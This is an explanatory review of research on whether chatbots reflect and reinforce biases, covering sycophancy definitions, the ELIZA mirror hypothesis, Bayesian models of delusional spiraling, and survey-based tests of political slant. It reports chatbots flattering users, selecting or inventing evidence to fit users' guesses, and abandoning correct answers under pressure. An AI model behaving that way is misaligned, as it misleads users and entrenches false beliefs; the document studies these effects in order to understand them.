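# Do chatbots reflect and reinforce the biases of their users, of researchers and of society?

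## What it means for a chatbot to reflect people's biases

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. People consult them about facts, health, politics, arguments at home and scientific data. A bias here is a consistent lean towards one conclusion, one group or one side of a dispute. Some leans are welcome. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, a large test of political slant, note that almost nobody wants a model to promote racism, however the request is worded. The harder cases are questions on which a society disagrees.

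A chatbot's bias can come from the society that wrote its training text, the people who built and trained it, or the user. A chatbot that leans the same way for everyone could nudge a whole population in one direction, while one that leans towards each user's views could make people on opposite sides of a dispute more certain.

### How developers build a chatbot, and where a bias can enter

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. During pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article or a web forum thread, and predicts how it continues. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to bring its predictions closer to the real text. Predicting a forum quarrel well requires some representation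 of how each side argues, so the model picks up opinions along with grammar. The mix of opinions is lopsided. For example, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the users of Reddit, a discussion site whose posts feed into training, are very unlike the general population.

After pre-training, a model can continue documents but is only a rudimentary assistant. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights so that the replies they prefer become more likely. Many of those preferences come from human raters who score or compare answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or more simply training on human ratings. The raters' standards can have odd effects. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) describes how Google tuned its early chatbot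 LaMDA on a few thousand turns of dialogue, which people had labelled for qualities such as being sensible and specific. When a test question asked for LaMDA's favourite island, "Hawaii" got a good mark, while "I don't know" got a bad one because it was not specific. LaMDA thus learned to name a favourite island even though it had never visited one. If raters also give higher marks to answers that agree with them, the same procedure teaches the model to agree.

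Developers can also influence a chatbot after training through a system prompt. These are instructions that the company, or a business building on its model, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither businesses nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks its own first, then those of the business, then the user's. Within those limits, a letting agency could give its chatbot a landlord's outlook without retraining the model.

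The user also influences the replies, because every message so far is part of the text that the model continues, which developers call the context. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that some models accept more than a million tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many chatbots also keep a memory, a short profile drawn from past chats, and Google's Gemini can use a user's web searches. An opinion can therefore reach the model long after the user typed it, in a conversation that never mentions it. Phrasing alone can also affect the reply. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that replies differed in complexity depending on whether the prompt used wording associated with women or with men.

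A chatbot draws its reply from a probability distribution, P(reply | system prompt, memory, conversation), which the weights determine. Society and raters influence the reply through the weights, which are normally the same for every user of a given model. The user influences it through the text to the right of the bar, and developers can influence it through both. An experimenter can isolate the user's influence by changing only the conversation and keeping the weights and system prompt fixed.

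### Five terms and one question about rent

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her city should cap rents. On a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), her view is at 60, and her question reveals this.

If her opinion pulls the answer to about 60 as well, the chatbot shows *reflection*, meaning that her bias has reappeared at roughly its original strength. If the training text as a whole leans towards rent caps to the same degree and is the source of the bias, the chatbot reflects society. An answer at 80 would be *amplification*, a bias stronger in the output than in its source. (The word also covers a user who ends up more biased than the source was.) Amplification has to be measured against a stated baseline, since an answer at 80 amplifies the tenant's 60 but only reflects a body of text that already stands at 80.

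*Projection* occurs when the tenant treats the answer as new, independent evidence even though her own phrasing shaped it. A researcher who types in a favourite hypothesis and then cites the chatbot's approval makes the same mistake. *Reinforcement* occurs when the conversation changes the tenant's own view, either by moving her to 75 or by leaving her at 60 but much surer of it. This can happen without any fault in the chatbot, for instance if it shows her a sound study that she did not know. A fawning answer may not change her view or how sure she is of it.

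*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts or other people's judgment warrant. One would suspect it if the chatbot told the tenant that rent caps work and later told her landlord that they are ruinous. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the popular definition comes from Sharma and colleagues, who define sycophancy as responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. That definition is little help with rent caps, because much of the disagreement is about values and there is no agreed truth to compare the responses with.

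*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that works better. A reply is sycophantic if the user gives a cue to a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the reply's reasoning worse, for example by dropping a caveat or a relevant alternative. Warmth alone does not count, and neither does changing position in response to a good argument. The rule has been tried on only 48 items, and someone still has to decide what a complete answer about rent caps would have contained.

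*Social sycophancy* is unwarranted approval of the user's actions or self-image. For example, the tenant mentions that she has stopped paying rent in protest, and the chatbot praises her courage. In *perspective sycophancy*, a term from Jain and colleagues, the chatbot explains the housing market as a tenant would see it, without telling her that she is right. A user would find this harder to notice than praise.

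Some researchers object to calling chatbots "sycophantic". A sycophant flatters in order to gain something, and *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that a language model has no interests to advance, so it proposes "complacent" instead. The objection is a reasonable warning against reading motives into software, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements, because researchers can count how often answers shift towards users' views without explaining why they do.

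### From ELIZA to the mirror hypothesis

People were projecting onto chatbots long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) presented a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging its users' sentences. The program scanned the input for a keyword, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and put one of the fragments into a stock phrase. For example, it matched "It seems that you hate me" to a template built around "you" and "me", and replied "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it could reply with a remark such as "Please go on".

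ELIZA's users supplied the background knowledge, insight and reasoning themselves, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He chose the psychiatric interview because a therapist who hears about a boat trip can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats; the patient assumes the question has some purpose. He reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but she still asked him to leave the room once she had begun typing to it. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote this story from his 1976 book. Korducki, writing for History.com, quotes the same book on how short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

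Even ELIZA reflected its programmer's assumptions as well as its users' words. Weizenbaum ranked the keyword "everybody" above "I", on the theory that people who talk in universals usually have someone particular in mind. If a user typed that everybody laughed at her, ELIZA would therefore ask whom she was thinking of.

Sejnowski (2022), a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, applied the idea to language models in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*. In Alan Turing's test, a human judge tries to tell from conversation alone whether the other party is a machine. Sejnowski suggested that we may learn more about the judge from such conversations, because what looks like intelligence in the model may be a reflection of the judge's own intelligence.

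He started from a puzzle. Three interviews had produced wildly different conclusions:

- Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, talked with LaMDA and came to think that statistics can amount to understanding.
- Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the same company, decided that LaMDA was sentient.
- Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, worked with David Bender to put absurd questions to OpenAI's model GPT-3, and found no understanding behind its fluent replies.

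When Hofstadter and Bender asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Sejnowski attributed this reply to a difference in how the interviewers had primed the model. The Salk Institute's news release *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) reports that GPT-3 replies "nonsense" to the Channel question if the user first tells it to answer nonsensical questions that way. The release wrongly credits the original exchange to Sejnowski.

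The hypothesis predicts that if independent raters score the intelligence of many interviewers and, separately, of the replies they receive, the two scores should be strongly correlated. It also predicts that the model should deepen a user's passionate views. The way a language model works gives some reason to expect the correlation, since a question in the vocabulary of neuroscience makes an answer in the same vocabulary the most likely continuation. Sejnowski says that ChatGPT sounds to him like another neuroscientist.

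But the mirror metaphor combines claims that could be true or false separately. One is that a model reflects a user's views, and another is that it amplifies them by deepening a passionate view. The Salk release adds a third, that interviewers' own biases grow stronger. Three interviews are not enough to test these claims separately, particularly when the interviewers used two different models and wanted different things from them. LaMDA's talk of its own feelings may also be partly due to raters who had marked down "I don't know" as an answer.

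*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) applies the idea to current chatbots and shifts the emphasis from the machine to the observer. It argues that people may recognise a mind in the replies because much of what they recognise comes from their own conception of a mind. This is projection, and it could occur even if the model gave every user identical answers.

### Tendencies that no interviewer put there

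The rival explanation is that models have stable leanings of their own, which the interviewer uncovers. In one such theory, Marks and colleagues propose that a pre-trained model can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine what users see. They are unsure how complete this account is.

Röttger and colleagues extracted 212 political issues and thousands of ways people ask for a piece of writing from records of real conversations, then combined them into prompts that named each issue in neutral terms. Another language model classified the stance of every reply. Each of the eight models tested, all from November 2024 or earlier, had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues. That stance was often neutral, but GPT-4o-mini was consistently for or against on 111 of the 212 issues. The user's opinion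 cannot explain these stances, because the prompts contained none. The leanings were also very similar across models from different developers, which is consistent with a common origin in the training text, though similar habits among raters would produce the same pattern.

A chatbot's stable leanings can still change. Röttger and colleagues could steer the models to any stance on most issues, though this was harder where the default stance was strong. Trhlik and colleagues varied only the task. They had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or pairs of outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model exchanged one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of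 2.47.

No user had voiced an opinion in that experiment either, so the shifts were not flattery. Most likely, the model's weights hold a range of leanings, including a default, and the context selects among them. If so, Sejnowski and his rivals each describe part of the process. The tenant's words may well shift the answer her way, but the leanings they select from came from material that other people supplied.

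### What to compare an answer with

To show that the tenant's opinion changed the answer, a researcher needs to know how the same model answers without it. The standard tool is a set of *paired prompts*, which are identical except for one feature, such as the user's stated view. The answer to the neutral version is a baseline for comparison, but it may itself be biased. Trhlik and colleagues found that all five models ranked the countries of the Global North (broadly, the richer ones) higher when given no task than they did on average across contexts. To show that an answer is itself biased, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with something outside the model, either established facts, where there are any, or a survey of what the public or experts think.

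To tell whether a chatbot amplifies a bias, researchers have to measure the bias in the source and in the output in the same units. *It's How You Ask* does this for style. It predicts the complexity of each reply from the complexity of the prompt, then tests whether this accounts for the whole gap between replies to women's and men's phrasing. The model added any part of the gap that the prompts' complexity doesn't explain.

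The natural way to judge whether a chatbot flatters users excessively is to compare its answers with people's. Jain and colleagues build on a test by Cheng and colleagues, who took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and compared models' verdicts with those of Reddit users. A model that is gentler than Reddit users isn't necessarily wrong. Such tests also don't measure whether users feel flattered. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and complained that none of the research evaluates human perception.

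To show that a chatbot reinforced a user's belief, researchers need to measure the belief on the same scale before and after the chat. They also need a comparison group who had no such chat, because opinions drift and answering the same questions twice can change them. A transcript alone is not enough, because a user who sounds certain by the end of a conversation may have been just as certain before it began.

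## Mathematical models of how agreement strengthens belief

Two groups of researchers published mathematical models of agreeable chatbots in February 2026. In both models, a chatbot's repeated agreement can make even a user who reasons perfectly surer of something false, mainly because she is wrong about where the chatbot's evidence comes from.

The models describe belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A person starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives a hypothesis before she sees the evidence. She then divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if a rival is true, and multiplies her odds by the result. Suppose she thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. A head is twice as likely with the double-headed coin, so one head moves her odds that the coin is double-headed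 from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%, which becomes her prior for the next toss. The rule works only if she is right about how the evidence reached her. A friend who tosses the coin out of sight and reports only the heads gives her no information, but if she thinks he reports every toss, she will soon be convinced that the coin is double-headed.

### Examples made to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat a sycophantic chatbot as a friend of this kind. Their user has seen some initial data, d0, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability p(h | d0). The conversation then has three steps:

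1. The user picks a hypothesis, h\*, with the probability she currently gives it, and tells the chatbot.
2. The chatbot supplies an example that would be typical if h\* were true. In symbols, it draws from p(d | h\*) and not from the real world.
3. The user assumes that the example did come from the real world, and updates by Bayes' rule.

The user's only error is projection, which here means counting an example built from her own guess as independent evidence for that guess. She makes this error without any wish to be proved right, and can make it even if the chatbot invents nothing.

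In a hypothetical game, a user tries to guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The true rule is "even numbers". After seeing 2-4-6, she gives a 50% chance to that rule and 50% to a narrower one, "even numbers rising by 2". If the game allows 100 even triples, 10 of which rise by 2, the triple 8-10-12 has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so it is ten times as likely under the narrow rule.

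If she mentions the narrow rule and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, her odds on that rule go from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. A second fitting triple raises them to 100:1, or 99%. The triple 2-8-14 would have refuted the narrow rule, because it is impossible under that rule, but a chatbot that looks for examples to fit her guess will never show her that triple.

For users who mention the broad rule, the chatbot draws from all 100 triples. One time in ten the triple rises by 2, and their belief in the narrow rule goes up to 91%. Otherwise the triple refutes the narrow rule, and their belief in it falls to 0. Half the users mention each rule, so their average belief in the narrow one after a single example is ½ × 91% + ½ × (1/10 × 91%), which is 50% again.

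| Belief in the false, narrow rule | Start | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user who sees only triples rising by 2 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Average user, examples fitted to each user's guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average user, random examples of the true rule | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays put whatever the numbers. The average new belief in a hypothesis h is

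Σ_d [ p(d | h) p(h | d0) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′ | d0) ] × [ Σ_h\* p(d | h\*) p(h\* | d0) ]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule, and its denominator is how often users expect to see example d. The second bracket is how often the chatbot supplies d. These quantities are equal and cancel because the chatbot builds its examples from the users' guesses. That leaves Σ_d p(d | h) p(h | d0), which equals p(h | d0), the belief that users started with. With an impartial chatbot, the second bracket would be the real frequency of d and nothing would cancel. Users' beliefs would then settle on the hypothesis whose predictions best match the world.

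Although the average stays steady, after many rounds about half the users are nearly certain of the narrow rule and the other half are nearly certain of the broad one. Those who believe the broad rule are right, but only by luck. This can happen without any reply being more extreme than the user's own opinion. The chatbot only reflects her guess, and her belief grows stronger because she counts each reflection as new evidence.

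### The test with 557 people

In an experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to discover the rule behind 2-4-6 by proposing triples of their own. They overwhelmingly proposed triples that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers". Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so these triples passed and seemed to confirm the guess. Klayman and Ha (1987) called this habit of testing cases that one expects to have the property in question a *positive test strategy*, and argued that it explains much of what psychologists had labelled "confirmation bias". The strategy is a sensible way to search for something rare, but it misleads when the guess is a narrower version of the true rule, as it was here, because every test then succeeds.

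Batista and Griffiths let the chatbot choose the triples, which separates its selection of evidence from the user's. They recruited 557 people online for three rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first and then two more triples. In each round, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

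| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Showed triples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Showed triples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default, with no instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise their thinking but none about which triples to show, and 11.8% found the rule. This was more than with the default chatbot, so praise was probably not what held people back, but with roughly 110 people in each group the difference could be chance.

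People who saw random triples discovered the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The gap between random and fitting triples, the comparison closest to the derivation, is nearly as large. Confidence also collapsed among people who saw random triples, which is a good sign because most of them had not found the rule and had reason to doubt their answer.

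Several of the comparisons that Batista and Griffiths had planned in advance were less clear:

- Fitting triples led to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143).
- The default chatbot and the fitting one did not differ significantly in discoveries (p = .686) or in confidence (p = .159).
- The default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one (p = .043), but only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction.

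The theory predicts no difference between the default and fitting chatbots, and they passed a further test for equivalence. However, the test's margin for equivalence was 11.9 percentage points in discovery rate, which is wider than the 8.2-point gap between the default and contradicting chatbots. The contradicting chatbot may have done worse than random triples because its examples also depended on the guess. For instance, 2-8-14 rules out "rising by 2" but still fits "rising in equal steps".

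Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of people in the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the fitting group. This can't explain the main result on confidence, because the average fall would still have been about 48 points even if all the missing people had kept their confidence unchanged.

The model explains the small rises in confidence less well. Two fitting examples raise the ideal reasoner's confidence from 50% to 99%, but they raised real participants' confidence by only 9.5 points. Some people were probably confident already after seeing 2-4-6, and others may have given the chatbot's examples less weight than the model assumes. The experiment also doesn't show why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human ratings may be the cause, or that the chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify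 it.

### Delusional spiraling in simulated conversations

A number puzzle with three rounds can't show how far a false belief might grow over weeks of chatting. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. "Delusional spiraling" means that a user becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief after talking to a chatbot at length. In the simulation the question has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and "safe" is true. Each round goes as follows:

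1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
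4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The first kind of user that Chandra and colleagues studied is naive, meaning that she assumes the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, π, is zero. Each claim for an answer therefore multiplies her odds on that answer by 60/40, or 1.5. If she starts at 50%, one claim that vaccines are dangerous makes her 60% confident that they are, and a second makes her 69% confident. The simulation counts a spiral as catastrophic once she is 99% sure of the false answer, which takes 12 more claims for it than against it.

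Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of conversations with a fully sycophantic chatbot (π = 1). A fully sycophantic chatbot passes on no real information, so the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with 50 rounds and got spirals in 44.5% of conversations at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

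Invented facts could mislead people even if a chatbot weren't sycophantic. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero. In the model, agreeing with the user therefore adds to the harm done by false claims.

It is hard to say which value of π is realistic. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues that implies 50–70% for leading models. That study measured how often models changed their answers to medical and mathematical questions under pressure from a user. The models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases.

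### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues tried to stop the chatbot from inventing facts by letting it choose only between the two true facts it had collected. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with π, and the increase was significant from π = 0.1.

When the user voices the false opinion, a fact picked at random supports her 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose between two facts can support her whenever at least one of them does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With five facts to choose from, the figure is 92%. Most of what she hears therefore favours the false answer, even though every statement is true.

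The other remedy is to warn the user. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates both π and the answer to her question during the conversation. The warning made spirals much rarer. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for π from 0.1 to 0.5, but declined at higher values because heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. A warned user with a very sycophantic chatbot typically stays close to 50% confidence, so she avoids the delusion but learns almost nothing. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2% of warned users became deluded at any value of π.

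Combining the two remedies did not remove the problem either, and spirals were still significantly more common than at baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. A truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than one that invented facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to "Bayesian persuasion", a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence.

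The title's phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" needs qualifying. The naive user reasons flawlessly, but from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial, and the 50% rate depends on that premise. If a user's picture of the chatbot is correct, Bayes' rule ensures that she is wrong in no more than 1% of the cases in which she is 99% sure. Averaged over the values of π that she considered possible, her chance of a catastrophic spiral is therefore about 1% at most, however long she talks. That is still a serious risk if it applies to everyone. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who remarked that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

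Konigsberg asks what happens when the user later talks to someone else. In an extension of the model, a friend takes the user's remarks at face value for ten rounds. After the user has talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot, the friend's average belief in the truth is 11.4 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial. Warned users pass on 85–95% of this effect, which Konigsberg calls contagion. But the measure doesn't distinguish error from ignorance. A warned user who has stayed at 50% has no knowledge to share, so her friend also ends up further from the truth, without having caught any delusion. (Qiu and colleagues' "lock-in hypothesis" extends the idea of a feedback loop between people and chatbots to whole societies.)

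### Users who discount praise or look elsewhere

Some people could resist better than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues regard as an upper limit. Someone who pays little attention to chatbots would be safer than an ideal reasoner who trusts them, and people may also have learned to expect flattery and allow for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, model two people with different priors who consult a chatbot that has useful information but slants it towards each person's prior. If they know the usual slant, they can subtract it and recover the information, so the conversation does not move their beliefs further apart. In the model, sycophancy does harm only when it is stronger than the user expects.

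They also ran an experiment with 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much a company would earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning. If agreement pushes people further towards what they already favour, those with opposite leanings should end up further apart.

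The ordinary chatbot instead brought the two sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices varied), even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% did, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as without any chat. More sycophancy therefore had the effect the theory predicts, but not enough to drive people apart. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

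Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, as one would expect if people learn from experience to discount flattery. A simpler explanation for the main result, however, is that the ordinary chatbot still gave people many reasons against their leaning, whereas the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's derivation gives none. The conversations also lasted no more than four minutes and mostly concerned decisions that people have little emotional stake in. Other experiments, including one by Rathje and colleagues on political attitudes, did find that sycophantic chatbots made people more certain.

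Both February models also leave out every source of information except the chatbot. How much an outside source would help depends on the kind of question. In the number game, seeing 2-8-14 once is enough to disprove the false rule. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, one true fact from a newspaper would lower a deluded user's confidence only from 99% to 98.5%, and she would need about a dozen to get back to even odds. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model a user whose beliefs can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional, and find that genuine outside information can dislodge her from a rigid belief.

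Users may check a chatbot's answers most often when the answers surprise them, which could make sycophancy worse. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised and gains nothing from agreement as such. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to make at least some answers sycophantic, because users are less likely to check an answer that matches what they already believe. If users check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is to exaggerate away from what they believe.

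The feedback loop is also an assumption. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for it in real conversations. They fitted a statistical model to about 390,000 messages from 19 people, a sample chosen because it contained delusional conversations. A version in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. This is evidence about which messages help predict later ones, but it can't prove that the chatbot caused anyone's delusion.

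The largest accumulated influence in those conversations was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A real chatbot that has endorsed a delusion may therefore keep endorsing it even after the user begins to have doubts. Neither February model includes this influence, since in both the chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced.

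## Tests of society's biases in chatbot answers

In the mathematical models above, a chatbot's slant came entirely from the user. Real chatbots also have a slant of their own. To measure it, researchers leave the user's opinion out of the prompt and compare the chatbot's answers with an outside source, such as a public survey, or with its own answers about a different group of people.

### Matching a model's answers with a population's

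Pollsters have already asked the public thousands of carefully worded questions, and researchers can ask a model the same ones. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and nine models from the companies OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to "A", "B", "C" and so on as its next token, without having it write an answer, and treated these probabilities as the model's spread of opinion. They then compared this spread with that of Americans in general and of 60 demographic groups.

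Their score takes into account how far apart two answers are on the scale. For each question, it is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps respondents would have to move along the scale to turn the group's distribution of answers into the model's. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options, "a great deal". A model that always picks the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks the last, "not at all", is three steps away and scores 0.

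On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Training on human ratings seemed to make the match worse. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been through pre-training, scored 0.772 for its match with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings, matched both groups less well, but was closer to the liberals, with scores of 0.661 and 0.711. One reason for the weaker match is that it often put nearly all its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, while the public was divided. All nine models poorly matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

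Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the method across countries, using 2,556 questions from two international surveys and one model from Anthropic. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They became most similar to those of Russians when the model was asked how a Russian would answer, but not when it was just asked in Russian. Even then, the model partly caricatured Russian opinion. For example, about 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian.

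### Opinions that depend on the form of the question

The main objection to these studies is that a questionnaire forces the model to choose, and it may not make that choice when it can write freely. When Durmus and colleagues let the model continue after its default answer on sex between unmarried people, it added that it did not make moral judgments. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that political scores shift substantially with the answer format. It also cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' answers could be statistically random once they corrected for the models' preference for options in certain positions. Santurkar and colleagues, however, shuffled the options and report that their results held.

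*On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (Pikuliak, 2024) repeated the international comparison with a baseline that ignored the questions and gave every option equal probability. The baseline's average similarity to the surveyed countries was 0.664, against 0.659 for Anthropic's model, and it scored higher than Anthropic's model in 53.8% of them. Countries had also answered different sets of questions, 1,129 in Germany but only 119 in Belgium, so a similarity of 0.68 with the USA and 0.61 with China is hard to interpret.

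This makes the ranking of countries weak evidence about whose opinions the model reflects. It doesn't mean that Anthropic's model was guessing, and Pikuliak doubts that it was. Equal odds match almost any divided population fairly well, while a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer matches badly wherever people disagree. The answers to single questions are better evidence. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41.2% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

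Pikuliak more strongly criticizes the Political Compass, an online quiz that many researchers have given to chatbots. It scores people on an economic axis using 19 questions and on a social axis using 43, including one about astrology. He simulated 1,000 quiz-takers who answered at random. The margin of error around a single result was often wide enough to include all four quadrants, so a chatbot's score in the "libertarian left" quadrant may mean very little.

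### What models write when they can write freely

Free-text tests avoid the forced choice, but researchers then have to turn prose into numbers, usually with a model judge (a language model that labels other models' answers). In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), each model comments on judges, journalists and political leaders in response to 15 prompts per person, and the judge marks every reply as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) towards that person. Researchers can then compare the averages for left-wing and right-wing figures. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), the judge compares the model's reply with a left-wing and a right-wing answer to the same request and places it on a scale between them. The judge also marks the reply for helpfulness, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never reaching a conclusion.

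Chatbots still show leanings when they aren't answering quizzes, although these are often milder. When Röttger and colleagues gave chatbots the writing requests described earlier, the chatbots took consistent stances on most issues, but many of those stances were neutral.

Chatbots' free-text answers also differ by country and company. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how a range of models described prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgments in these descriptions differed between models from different parts of the world. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models split into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

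The creators named in the title are only part of the explanation, because the same model's assessments of people also differed between languages. The company is the same in every language, so the text available in each language probably matters too. A company's rules can also vary by language. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, cite a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English.

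Their review concludes that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, though some models and issues are exceptions. A single model can be to the right on immigration and to the left on reproductive rights. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties, using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice quiz, and found that larger models leaned further left. This test was also a questionnaire, and the language the questions were asked in affected the result.

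### Slant as readers and companies rate it

Another way to test answers for slant is to ask the people who read them. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. An accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it, which could explain the Republicans' ratings but less naturally explains the Democrats'. Many of the models took a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted the resulting answers.

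AI companies also have commercial and political reasons to measure slant. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI had published its own evaluation a month earlier.

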